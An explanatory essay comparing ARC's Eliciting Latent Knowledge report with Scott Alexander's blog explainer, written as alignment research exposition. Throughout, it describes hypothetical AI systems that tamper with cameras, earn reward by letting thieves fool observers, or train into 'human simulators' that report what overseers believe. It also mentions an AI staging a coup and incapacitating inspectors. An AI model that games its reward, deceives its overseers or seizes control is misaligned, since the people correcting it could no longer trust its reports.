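# How Astral Codex Ten explained ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge

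## The problem, the report and the two blog posts

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report truthfully what it knows, including facts that its human overseers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the problem in a long technical report in December 2021. ARC is a small nonprofit that works on AI alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. In early 2022 it ran a contest with cash prizes for proposed solutions.

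Scott Alexander covered ELK in two posts on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In January 2022 he advertised the contest in a few sentences of *Open Thread 207*. In July he explained the problem at length for lay readers in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). The contest had ended five months earlier, as he says in the last paragraph, so of the two posts, only the open-thread notice could have brought in entrants.

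### What the problem is

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu start with a model that learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning algorithm then searches for actions that lead to predicted footage people like. But footage may look pleasant because the scene is pleasant or because somebody has interfered with the camera, and the search can find actions that lead to either outcome.

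Once an action has compromised the camera, the picture no longer depends on what happens in the room, so a model that still predicts the picture correctly must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore write that the model "knows" about the tampering, keeping the word in quotation marks. The knowledge is latent because it shapes the predicted video but doesn't appear in it, and the video looks fine. A solution to ELK would train the model to tell a person who asks that the camera is not showing the real room.

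The authors keep to plain questions, such as whether a camera shows what is actually happening. The answer is a fact about the outside world, and people understand what the question means. Nobody has to settle what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". An evaluator could also reject a plan after one honest "no", even without working out how the tampering was done.

The obvious approach is to train the model on questions paired with correct answers, but people can supply reliable answers only when they can tell what happened, and the most important questions are about situations where they can't. ARC's first attempt is to train on the easy cases and hope the model also answers honestly in the hard ones. Much of the report is about how this can fail.

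### The terms

A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node stands for something that may vary, such as whether a diamond is in a room or the voltage on a wire. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Once the values of some nodes are fixed, the rules of probability give the likelihood of every combination of values for the rest. The authors call this calculation inference.

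The predictor is a model that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. In the report's main test case, it does this by inference in a Bayes net. It fixes the nodes for the earlier footage and the actions, computes probabilities for all the other nodes, and outputs the probabilities for the later footage.

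The reporter is a second output, or "head", that the designers attach to the predictor. It shares the predictor's internal computation so that it can answer human questions about it. The designers train the reporter on examples, so it learns some way of answering that scores well on those examples, which may not be the honest one.

A direct translator is a reporter that answers questions by converting the values in the predictor's net into values in the human's. For instance, the predictor's net might record what is at every point in space, while a human thinks in terms such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator would then convert the diamond's coordinates into whichever human description fits.

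A human simulator is a reporter that answers with what a human looking at the same evidence would believe. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and reasons about them as the human would, so it makes any mistake the footage would lead a human to make.

Let *v₁* be the footage before the action, *a* the action, *v₂* the footage after it, and *z* everything else in the predictor's net. The predictor computes the probability distribution P(*z*, *v₂* | *v₁*, *a*) and outputs only the part about *v₂*. Let *h* be the nodes in the human's net. The direct translator applies a translation function *f* to *z* to get *h*. The human simulator doesn't use *z* and instead computes P_human(*h* | *v₁*, *a*, *v₂*), the conclusion a person would draw from the footage and the action. Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator as filling in what the human *should* believe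 and the human simulator as filling in what the human *would* believe. If the camera is doctored well enough, *z* contains the doctoring but *v₂* shows no sign of it, so the two reporters give different answers.

ARC's documents define the human's net slightly differently. In the report's opening test case, it is the human labellers' mental model of the world. In the contest announcement, Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it covers everything humans understand after AI assistants have run experiments and weighed arguments for them, using limited computation. ELK concerns facts that the predictor's net reflects but even this improved human net lacks. ARC expects that people could understand these facts with enough time or assistance, so ELK does not depend on truths beyond human comprehension. ARC calls the underlying difficulty an ontology mismatch, a difference between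 the AI's basic concepts and those of humans.

Christiano and colleagues expect any real model to reason in a much messier way than a Bayes net. They chose this simple case because it lets them spell out what each kind of reporter would do, and because a training method that fails there already falls short of their standard, which is to work however the model reasons.

### ARC and Astral Codex Ten

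In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (January 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described ARC as about a year old and made up of two people, Christiano and Xu. Cotra, the report's third author, was therefore not on the staff.

The three authors write that many researchers had pointed to similar problems over the previous ten years. They describe their own contribution as a more precise account of the problem, the possible approaches and why it appears hard. The report is well over 45 pages long. After the toy example of an AI guarding a diamond in a vault, it covers the simple training strategy and its failure, ARC's research procedure, attempts to improve the training data, and attempts to favour honest reporters by penalising the alternatives. It ends with the authors' reasons for optimism.

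The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited questions from outside well before there was any prize money. In *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the report, it offered to answer questions throughout December, "no matter how basic or confused", and mentioned that it was hiring. It said it wanted readers to understand the research well enough to start doing it themselves. The contest announcement repeats the invitation under the heading "Ask dumb questions!"

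Alexander is an American psychiatrist who writes under a pseudonym. His blog Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, goes back to January 2021; the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Scott Alexander* lists a post from the 21st. The blog covers many subjects, and Alexander gave some of them a recurring Monday slot. Its *Sitemap* for 2021 includes "Mantic Monday", on forecasting, and "Model City Monday", on new cities. The explainer has the label "Machine Alignment Monday", the slot for AI alignment, above its first line.

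The open threads are separate weekly posts where readers discuss whatever they like, with a few announcements from Alexander at the top. The ELK notice was the first announcement in its thread. For an explanation, it linked to the contest and to Karnofsky's pitch for entering it.

Regular readers already knew something about the subject when each post appeared. A week after the notice, Alexander's comment of the week in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 208* (2022) was a correction from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who thought Alexander had misdescribed his position in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI risk. Alexander also assumes some knowledge of the field in the explainer, where he offers readers an "alignment refresher" and counts Christiano among the "familiar names".

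### The sequence of dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 December 2021 | ARC posts the report |
| 3 January 2022 | ARC announces the contest |
| 5 January 2022 | Karnofsky publishes his pitch for entering |
| 14 January 2022 | Cut-off for the first round of judging |
| About 17 January 2022 | The open-thread notice appears |
| 26 January 2022 | ARC names the first-round winners |
| 15 February 2022 | Deadline for submissions |
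| About March 2022 | ARC publishes the final results |
| 25 July 2022 | The explainer appears |

The report gives only the month of its release. The day comes from LessWrong's index page on the subject, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Karnofsky wrote on Wednesday 5 January of a contest "starting this week", which fits the contest's announcement on Monday 3 January.

The open-thread notice probably appeared on Monday 17 January, a week before Open Thread 208. That thread came out on 24 January and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 210* (2022) on 7 February, so the whole-numbered threads were appearing weekly. By 17 January the first round had closed, since it included only proposals from before 14 January, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. A reader who first heard of the contest through the blog had about four weeks left to learn the problem and submit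 a proposal.

March is the most likely month for the final results. The Alignment Research Center's list of posts dates the contest to January and February, and ARC promised when it closed submissions that it would post about the winning proposals within the next month. The explainer's date is much more certain, because the post is headed "Machine Alignment Monday 7/25/22" and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released an audio version with the same heading two days later.

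The explainer appeared seven months after the report, so Alexander could also draw on the contest results, a progress summary that Xu wrote in April, and the first published objections. His post partly explains the technical report and partly surveys where the problem stood by the summer.

### The explainer in outline

The post has five parts. In the first, "There Is No Shining Mirror", Alexander describes a language model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and argues that training it on correct answers might teach it to say whatever its questioner believes. "Two Heads Are Better Than One" introduces ELK and the idea of attaching a truth-telling head to an AI that does something else, such as a strawberry-picking robot. Part III, "Ipso Facto, Ergo ELK", retells the story of the vault and the diamond. The fourth and longest part, whose title is a joke about turning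 into a paperclip, covers Bayes nets, the direct translator and the human simulator. It then presents three of the dozen or so strategies that Alexander counts in the report, each with ARC's reason for rejecting it. The last part, "The Benevolent Order Of ELKs", gives ARC's case for working on the problem, the outcome of the contest and one of the ideas it produced. It also includes a long objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Xu's April estimate of the chances of a full solution. Alexander ends by directing anyone with ideas to the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, or to a job application at ARC.

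## The diamond in the vault: ARC's version and the blog's

ARC's report, by Christiano and colleagues, and Alexander's explainer on Astral Codex Ten both describe an AI that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. The owners watch through a camera, which can keep showing a diamond after the real one is gone. In ARC's version the AI learns to predict camera footage, while in Alexander's it learns to earn rewards. The difference matters because ELK presupposes that the AI knows something its owners don't, and the two designs give different reasons to believe this.

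### Prediction and search in ARC's vault

ARC's SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators (parts a computer can move or switch). Its owners can see the room but can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they design an AI to do it for them.

The predictor learns to forecast the video that would follow a proposed sequence of actions. Its training scores each forecast on how well it matches what the camera then records, and human approval plays no part in the score.

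People then rate the predicted videos. They can check some action sequences directly, but many are too complicated, so they judge those by the predicted result alone. The designers train another model to imitate the ratings so that the system can score plans by itself. The system then searches through possible action sequences, and the vault carries out the one whose predicted video scores best. Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing the simplest search, which tries every sequence in turn.

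In the symbols used earlier, with *r*(*v₂*) for the score of a later video, the search looks for the action *a* that gives the highest expected value of *r*(*v₂*), where *v₂* follows the predictor's distribution P(*v₂* | *v₁*, *a*). The score depends only on the video, not on where the diamond is, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can score as well as one that stops the thief. The search may settle on any of these plans without any part of the system malfunctioning or wanting to deceive anyone, because the predictor only has to predict the video correctly and the search only has to find one that scores well.

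The designers train the reporter separately, on easy cases in which a weak AI controls the actuators and either leaves the camera alone or tampers with it so clumsily that people notice. If asked about the strong AI's plans, an honest reporter would reveal both the fake and the doctored camera, and people could reject those plans before the vault carried them out.

### Rewards in Alexander's vault

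Alexander's AI learns by trial and error in millions of simulated burglaries. At first it "flails randomly", then it shifts towards strategies that win. As it nears superintelligence, it starts producing traps that nobody designed. In one, a thief reaches the diamond and seems to vanish. Because the owners can no longer judge the AI's methods, they judge its results by looking at the camera picture at the end of each run. They press a reward lever if they see the diamond and a punishment lever if they don't.

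Then a simulated thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the camera lens and leaves with the real one. The observer sees a diamond and rewards the AI, so training adjusts it towards helping thieves who bring photos. Alexander adds that the AI might discover the trick without a thief, by altering the images the camera sends.

The photo fits the original. In the report, a robber may put up a fake screen that later rips, and in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a robber hides the theft behind a screen showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. Alexander changes the AI, however. The report calls its design "model-based RL". Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system to act in ways that earn a high score. A model-based system does this by predicting the results of its actions and planning with those predictions. Alexander describes something closer to model-free reinforcement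 learning, in which rewards and punishments adjust the system's behaviour directly and no separate part predicts the video.

He warns readers not to think of the thief as "defeating" or "fooling" the AI, which might be clever enough to stop the thief easily. The warning also applies to ARC's version, where the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show. The photo fools only the people watching, and a more capable AI wouldn't change that. The warning is useful because readers could otherwise easily mistake the problem for a weakness in a burglar alarm and look for a smarter alarm.

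Alexander's explanation of the point is weaker. The AI "was always a reward-getting machine", he writes, and it can get more reward by cooperating with the thief than by thwarting him. But under his own rule, the AI earns the same reward whether it thwarts the thief or lets him tape up a photo, because both end with a picture of a diamond. Cooperating earns more only if the AI sometimes fails to stop thieves, and he has just supposed that it could stop them trivially. The argument works without the extra reward, because training gives the AI no reason to avoid dishonest behaviour that scores the same as honest behaviour. ARC's search likewise favours neither.

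The simulations raise a problem that ARC's version avoids. A program that simulates a vault has to keep track of the simulated diamond. The owners could base the reward on that record instead of the camera picture, and the photo trick would then be punished. Alexander doesn't explain why they can't. In ARC's version the vault is a physical building, so the owners have no such record.

### Where the AI's knowledge comes from

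ARC's predictor can't forecast doctored footage correctly without accounting for the doctoring. If it ignored a photo taped over the lens, it would predict footage of a man lifting a diamond off a pedestal, and training would penalize that mistake.

Alexander's agent needs to behave in a way that ends with a diamond in the picture, and it might find a way to do that without keeping any record of where the diamond went. For example, it could leave thieves alone when they carry photos. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues list signs that a model really knows a fact. One is that the fact affects how well the model does in training. Another is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and improves its score by doing so. Once the photo is up, the agent gets the same reward wherever the diamond is, so neither sign is present for the diamond's location.

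A perfect photo in front of the camera raises a similar doubt about ARC's predictor, which must represent the photo but may not represent what happened behind it. Representing the photo may be enough for ARC's purpose, since one honest "no" to the question of whether the camera can be trusted is reason to reject the plan.

Alexander's agent may well know where the diamond is, since an AI that can outwit every thief has probably learned to keep track of what thieves are after. But Alexander assumes this in the explainer, writing that the AI can be sure of the facts because "it's superintelligent or whatever". A reader could conclude that the problem won't arise until AI is superintelligent. In ARC's version, it arises as soon as a model can predict footage that people misread. ARC notes in passing that even this model may need training on increasingly sophisticated plans before it can foresee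 the results of the cleverest ones.

The change also moves the fault to the goal the agent learned. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper on AI systems that come to pursue goals of their own, distinguishes what people optimize a system for from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. It classes planning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible plans for those that do well by some objective. In ARC's vault, the optimizer is a search that the designers wrote, and they chose what it should look for. In Alexander's, whatever the agent aims at formed inside a network during training, and nobody can look it up. He concludes that people thought they were training an AI to do one thing but were training it to do something else. That is a real problem in AI alignment, and it predates ELK. It invites the reply that the owners should reward the right thing,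 whereas ARC's version leads directly to the question of how to get at the predictor's latent knowledge.

ARC's report gives some support for Alexander's choice. It describes a video predictor as the cleanest case, but a footnote says the problem carries over "almost verbatim" to model-free agents that have acquired useful knowledge in training. The report also includes a story about rewards, in which an AI called Cakey bakes cakes, gets a score from 1 to 10 for each, and eventually stages a coup so that people must rate all its cakes as 10s for ever. Karnofsky's January summary of ELK also refers to rewards.

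Cakey appears late in the report, though, where ARC explains how a solution to ELK might fit into a larger plan. ARC postpones the case in which a trained model itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and admits to having "very little idea" how hard ELK will be there. If Alexander's agent has learned to pursue a goal in that way, his post starts with the case ARC postponed.

### The truth-telling head

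In the fourth part of the explainer, Alexander returns to ELK. He attaches a second head to the security AI, trains it to report truthfully on the AI's "innards", and asks it whether the diamond is really safe. This is now ARC's problem, because people want a plain answer about the diamond but can't check it or read the AI's internal state, which the new head can draw on. Alexander also explains that a head that tells people what they already believe will do as well in training as an honest one. The footnote about model-free agents covers this set-up, provided that the AI knows where the diamond is.

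Alexander first uses the word "predictor" without having explained it, in the heading of his third sample strategy, which is about reporters that give the same answer "with many different types of predictor". In the text below the heading he writes "security AI" instead, but the passage he then quotes from the report uses the term "predictor" again. Readers have to guess that the two are the same thing.

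His reason for wanting a separate head also differs from ARC's. He asks why a misaligned strawberry-picking robot would undermine itself by giving people grounds to mistrust it. His answer is a separate head that shares the robot's memory but is trained to tell the truth instead of to pick strawberries. That question only comes up for an AI with aims to protect. ARC's predictor has none in the basic scenario, and ARC attaches the reporter to it simply because the reporter needs access to what the predictor has computed.

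Alexander and ARC would also use the AI's answers differently. Alexander would ask an AI whether an action will lead to murder and, if it answered yes, try to debug and retrain it. ARC would use the answers to choose among plans. If the ratings took honest answers into account, the same powerful search could continue, and plans that tamper with the camera would no longer get the highest ratings. Alexander's sample question is also harder than ARC's question of whether a diamond is on a pedestal, because whether a death is murder depends on somebody's intentions.

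### Mirrors, strawberries and chess

Alexander prepares the ground for the vault with three examples of his own.

Alexander credits the first, the broken mirror, to a researcher he met. A nearly identical exchange appears in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. According to *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a paper on language models in museums, the model that answered that the mirror would shatter had 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the one that predicted seven years of bad luck had 175 billion. On TruthfulQA's 817 questions, the best model was truthful 58% of the time and people 94%, and the largest models did worst. So the pattern he describes is real, although the smallest model's answer, "You smash a mirror", is true mainly because it is uninformative.

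*TruthfulQA* gives two possible explanations. Larger models may be better at imitating their training text, including its falsehoods, or the questions may exploit some other weakness of large models. Alexander mentions only the first. He also infers that the model "knows" the superstition is false, based on a follow-up question he admits he hasn't tried.

Still, the mirror example is a better introduction to ELK than his vault. A language model trains by predicting text, much as ARC's predictor trains by predicting video, and in both cases the problem is how to get from good predictions to honest answers. Christiano and colleagues make this connection too, writing that as language models improve, it will become harder to tell whether the models are using words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say. Alexander used a predictor in his first part but replaced it with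 a reward-trained agent in his third.

The mirror example is limited because everybody knows what happens when a mirror breaks. Trainers can mark the superstitious answer wrong, and Alexander thinks this would probably stop the AI from giving it. For the difficult cases, he has to imagine an AI that is smarter than its trainers and notices a mistake in their list of correct answers. The AI could then match the whole list only by saying what its trainers believe.

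The strawberry picker illustrates a different failure, in which the robot learns the wrong lesson from a correct reward. In the vault, the reward itself was wrong because the lever depended on the picture. People reward the robot for putting strawberries in a bucket, but the strawberries are the only red things around and the glint of the bucket is the brightest light, so it learns to throw red things at lights. Outdoors, it pulls off somebody's reddish nose and throws it at a streetlight. The robot also doesn't fit the vault story's "reward-getting machine", since it has learned to care about colours and lights rather than reward. Alexander calls the passage in the explainer a refresher, having covered such unintended goals three months earlier in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, an Astral Codex Ten post meant "to popularize obscure and hard-to-understand areas of AI alignment".

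ARC's report also uses a strawberry as an example, but for a different purpose. It describes an AI that makes a strawberry from scratch and puts it on a plate. The reporter doesn't have to settle whether the object is really a strawberry, because nobody has decided which arrangements of atoms count as one. It does have to answer honestly about where the object came from, such as whether somebody picked it from a plant. The example is about which questions ELK has to cover, rather than about goals.

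Alexander illustrates what ARC says about heads with a chess example that is wrong. When a chess AI trains by playing against itself, he writes, one head gets rewarded for making black win and the other for making white win. ARC's report has a second head for the reporter but no chess example, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's well-known self-taught program, has a different design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a single network that is updated continually during training, and its latest version plays both black and white in the practice games.

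That network does have two heads, but their goals are not opposed. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a policy head, which suggests moves, and a value head, which estimates how the game will end. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), the policy head learns from the choices the program makes after searching ahead, and the value head learns from the results of finished games. The program also uses one model for both players when it looks ahead, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out for AlphaGo Zero, a closely related Go program.

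Alexander would have explained the problem better if he had described AlphaZero accurately. Its value head uses the same internal computation as the head that picks the moves, and it estimates who will win from the current position, which is close to what ARC wants from a reporter. The comparison also shows why ARC's problem is hard. A computer can score the result of every chess game without error, so the value head trains on true answers, but nobody can supply true answers about a theft that left no trace on camera.

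### Why better cameras don't solve it

Installing more cameras is the obvious response to both stories, but the score would still depend only on what the sensors show. In ARC's design, a new camera makes *v₂* longer because the predictor must now forecast two videos. The search then looks for actions that make both videos look good. This is harder than making one look good, and may be hard enough in practice.

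Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to set up many independent sensors, but they give two reasons for not relying on them. First, a sufficiently sophisticated system might get around any number of sensors. Even if the sensors held up against one system, they might fail against another, and the researchers want a training method that works in the worst case. Second, the owners would be adding cameras to protect the diamond from the SmartVault's own AI. The researchers call this "unnecessarily dangerous and unstable" and would prefer that powerful systems weren't searching for plans to fool people in the first place.

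ARC treats human inspectors as another kind of sensor. Someone could visit the vault and write a report on what they found, but in the worst case, the AI would incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself.

ARC also thinks it is not enough to avoid building systems that choose plans nobody understands. If such systems turn out to be very effective, someone will have a strong incentive to build one and may deploy it despite the risk. A solution to ELK would let people keep the powerful search without rewarding it for tampering.

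Alexander suggests that the owners could demand 3D models of the whole room or hire a very good security expert to make the camera unhackable. He dismisses both as "trivial kludges", too boring for ARC to spend time on. He treats the vault as a metaphor for a broader class of situations, and tells readers to assume that they live in "Security Hell", where they can never be fully sure that nobody has hacked their sources of information.

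This gets the rules of the problem right, and a little later Alexander explains that ARC is preparing for the worst case. "Boring" is unfair to the authors, who recommend the extra sensors. More importantly, he omits their second reason. A reader can accept Security Hell as the premise of a puzzle and still think the owner of a real vault should just keep buying cameras, without noticing that every new camera would be there to guard against the owner's own AI.

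## Direct translator or human simulator: what the blog kept and what it dropped

Alexander's truth-telling head and the component ARC attaches to its predictor are both reporters. Training may turn either one into a direct translator or a human simulator.

People who worked on the problem sometimes mistakenly used "reporter" to mean only the honest kind. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, one participant contrasted a "fast, simple human imitator" with a "slow, complex reporter". Alexander invites the same mistake in the Astral Codex Ten explainer when he calls the ELK head "our purpose-trained truth-telling AI", which describes what its designers hope to get. He correctly describes the contest, though, as a search for a strategy that makes the reporter end up as the translator and not the simulator.

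### How each reporter reaches its answer

The translator answers from *z*, the part of the predictor's net other than the footage and the action. The simulator doesn't use *z*, so it takes only the predicted footage from the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues spell out both procedures for a toy universe, John Conway's Game of Life. This is a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to fixed rules. The predictor has the rules and tracks individual cells. The humans in this universe see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and they explain the changing totals with a short list of objects. One of these, "D", has five cells and moves diagonally. The humans class anything they can't identify as "active" or "stable".

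Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a D is at a certain place at a certain time. The translator knows which pattern of live cells makes up a D. It goes through the histories of the grid that the predictor considers possible and adds up the probabilities of those that contain the pattern at that place and time:

P_translator(D) = Σ P(*z*) × [1 if *z* contains the pattern, 0 if not]

The simulator reduces each history to the totals that humans would see, written *o*(*z*), and asks how likely they would then think a D was:

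P_simulator(D) = Σ P(*z*) × P_human(D | *o*(*z*))

If two histories differ in their cells but produce the same totals, only the translator can treat them differently. In the vault, the same is true of a real diamond and a perfect photo of one, provided the actions also look the same to a human.

The translator is easy to define here because somebody has specified which cells make up a D. For the general case, Christiano and colleagues admit they can't say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, so it should be possible to translate between them by way of reality. They think research can proceed without a general definition as long as there are test cases, like this one, where the honest answer is clear.

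### Why both reporters can pass the same training

Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the reporter's network in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly its answers fit the labels people have given. Because those people labeled what they saw in the footage, a reporter that reasons exactly as they do will match every label, including the wrong ones, while the translator will match only the correct ones.

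Suppose 990 of 1,000 labelled runs of the vault have correct labels. In the other 10, somebody has tampered with the camera so well that the labellers mark the diamond as safe when it is gone. Suppose also that the predictor knows what happened in each run, that the translator turns this knowledge into answers perfectly, and that the simulator copies the labellers' reasoning perfectly. Each answer that differs from its label adds one to the loss.

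| Training set | Translator's loss | Simulator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 runs, with 10 wrong labels | 10 | 0 |
| The 990 correctly labelled runs | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 runs, with the 10 labels corrected | 0 | 10 |

With the wrong labels included, training penalises the translator for 10 true answers, so the simulator has the lower loss. Without those runs, the two tie. The designers can then train a reporter with a perfect score and still not know which kind they have. On a new run with undetectable tampering, the translator would report that the diamond is gone and the simulator that it is safe, but the designers wouldn't know which answer was true.

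Correcting the 10 labels would be enough to favour the translator over the human simulator, but the owners want a reporter because they can't tell what happened in those cases.

The human simulator scores better than the direct translator only when labellers make systematic mistakes, which follow from how people interpret the evidence. If a labeller presses the wrong button by accident, both reporters lose a point, because the simulator copies the labeller's reasoning and not the slip.

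ARC's report concentrates on the tie. In an appendix, ARC says it sees many promising ways to reduce or tolerate labelling errors, such as penalising an answer only when a human is confident that some alternative is better, or training an AI critic to point out how the human might be mistaken. In the example, a critic might mention that a photo could be covering the lens, and the labellers might then decline to judge the 10 tampered runs. That would have the same effect as deleting those runs, so the designers would be back at the tie.

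When two reporters fit the data equally well, which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Christiano and colleagues think that a bias towards honest reporters would survive a small number of errors in the data. If an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples to learn, they write, designers can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They acknowledge that others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have treated errors as the main obstacle. Yudkowsky expected that for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best way to predict the labels would always involve modelling the mind of the person supplying them. ARC focuses on inductive bias because it thinks a flaw in the data is easier to repair than a bias towards the wrong reporter.

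### The explainer's version of the argument

Alexander presents both halves of this argument before he introduces ELK. In the mirror section of the Astral Codex Ten post, the trainer's list of answers contains one mistake, which favours an AI that says what people believe. Alexander then supposes that the list contains no mistakes. Telling the truth and saying what people believe now fit the list equally well, so training on it doesn't favour either rule.

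Scott Alexander makes the argument several times, so a reader who misses it in one form will probably get it in another. He writes that a head which says what people want to hear will do "as well or better" in tests of truthfulness than an honest one. The phrase covers both the case where the two score equally and the case where the testers' errors favor the dishonest head. He applies the same reasoning to the goals of the vault's security AI, and finally quotes ARC's statement of it.

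The mirror section also shows that more than two kinds of reporter can fit the training data, which a comparison of two reporters can hide. Alexander's AI first learns to answer every question with "Nothing; anyone who says otherwise is just superstitious", even when the question is about sticking a fork in an electrical socket. More varied examples rule that out, but the AI might then have learned to give whatever answer would get the most votes on the question-and-answer website Quora. Christiano and colleagues likewise write that many reporters would score well in training. They focus on the human simulator because it is the alternative they most need to rule out.

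Alexander's quotation from ARC omits a short paragraph without marking the gap. In that paragraph, Christiano and colleagues say they won't worry much about human mistakes that favour the simulator, and refer readers to the appendix. Without it, the two halves of the quotation seem equally important. Alexander further emphasises such mistakes by introducing the mistaken label as a "particularly nasty" way for training to go wrong, so a reader may think ELK is mostly a problem of careless labelling.

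Alexander also overstates the effect of errors in the training data. If the training runs include thieves who fool the observers, he writes, the AI will "definitely" learn to convince humans that the diamond is safe. ARC claims only that the learning process would favour the simulator, and allows in an appendix for a bias strong enough to outweigh a few errors. He writes that if the two reporters tie, the AI will decide "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin". That conveys the uncertainty well, but the training process, not the AI, determines which reporter emerges. ARC's attempts to penalise the simulator depend on designers being able to change that process.

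### Circles and lines

Alexander writes of Bayes nets, "I don't know much about these", and guesses from a picture that they resemble causal diagrams or neural networks. The comparison to causal diagrams is good, but the comparison to neural networks leads him to write that the AI's knowledge corresponds to "circle activations and weights", which are features of a neural network and not of a Bayes net. In Christiano and colleagues' test case, a neural network carries out calculations that amount to inference in a Bayes net.

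An explainer for lay readers can leave out the nets, since ARC's training strategies don't depend on them. The nets can also mislead readers because, as a commenter on ARC's contest pointed out, people could print out and study the AI's net, but nobody knows what a human's net looks like.

But leaving out the nets makes the Astral Codex Ten explainer somewhat less accurate about the two reporters. Alexander writes that the human simulator "ignores what the security AI is thinking" and focuses on what a human would think "in that situation". He doesn't mention that the simulator takes the predicted footage from the AI. This is why it is right so often, since it gives the true answer whenever the footage would lead a sensible person to the truth.

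Alexander's account of how a reporter could become a simulator is also doubtful. He argues that a reporter needs a good model of the human's net in order to translate, and can then use that model to work out what a human would expect to hear. But a translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's variables to concepts such as "diamond" and "room". It doesn't need a model of how a human reasons from a picture of a diamond to the belief that the diamond is safe. Alexander relies on this difference himself a few paragraphs later, when he explains why a translator might be simpler than a simulator.

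In ARC's account, the reporter trains on human answers and can learn from them how humans reach those answers, so translation doesn't have to supply the missing knowledge. Christiano and colleagues add that the predictor probably already has a good model of human behaviour, because people are part of the world it predicts, and a reporter that shares its computation could reuse that model. They don't rely on this, since a reporter might learn to model humans even if the predictor never did.

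### Ontology mismatch

In the contest announcement, the Alignment Research Center says that all its counterexamples are based on an ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor's net and the human's use different basic concepts.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a chair. They imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fundamental fields, so nothing in its neural net has to represent a single chair that persists over time. If someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, the AI should still say yes, because people explain why it looks the same by saying it is the same chair. But if somebody secretly swapped it for a replica at 7:05, the AI would be plainly wrong to say that nothing had happened. A translator has to find whatever in the fields distinguishes an undisturbed chair from a good replica.

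"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses physics because it makes for simple examples, but ARC doesn't consider a deep disagreement about physics very likely. ARC worries most about messy mismatches, where the AI's way of thinking doesn't break down into concepts people would recognise. Its example is large language models, in which researchers can identify some of the computations but not many others. ARC also allows that such models may think mostly in human concepts that researchers haven't yet located.

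The tie in the worked example is hard to break because of the mismatch between human and AI concepts. If people and the AI shared the same concepts, an AI assistant could explain the tampering to the labellers, who would then label the 10 runs correctly, and the human simulator would score worse than the direct translator. A participant in the Alignment Research Center's contest thread argued that without the mismatch, having AIs explain things to humans could prevent the trickery.

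The same participant proposed rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people can find when they examine its network. One reply was that the most effective way of predicting might be incomprehensible to humans, so a developer who insisted on familiar concepts would get a weaker predictor than a less careful competitor. Another was that if training a reporter costs about 10% as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost adds only another 10%, whereas restricting the predictor could add far more. ARC therefore wants a solution that doesn't restrict the predictor's concepts.

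The owners' question is still simple. One reply in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report describes a robber whose technology people couldn't understand with the computing power available, but they would still understand that the diamond is gone.

Alexander mentions that the AI's net is probably very different from ours and that the ELK head has to translate between the two "ontologies". He later repeats ARC's example of an AI that models the world in terms of low-level physics, as an objection to one of the sample strategies. But he never says that this difference underlies all the counterexamples. In his telling, people can't label the hard cases mainly because a thief has fooled the camera, so the problem looks like one of poor visibility that more footage or a clever assistant could solve.

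### Which human the simulator simulates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has already accounted for the clever assistant. In its contest announcement, the human has AI assistants, though the designers have only limited computation to train them.

The limit comes from ARC's requirement that a solution be competitive. Aligning a system must take only a little more computation than training it without alignment work, or developers will be tempted to skip it. Christiano and colleagues argue that gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with less computation than any process people can follow. They compare a future, more powerful version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might take much more computation to train. If so, the computation needed to train the predictor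 may not be enough to train assistants that could teach people everything the predictor has learned.

The meaning of "human simulator" therefore changes during the report. Christiano and colleagues explain in a footnote that the term now covers a reporter that does as well as it can with the best net humans can understand, and that they are keeping the old name "for ease". This simulator is much harder to catch than the original. It can spot any trick the labellers and their assistants could spot, and it fails only where the predictor's knowledge goes beyond theirs. One example in the report is a plan that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that depends on physics people don't understand.

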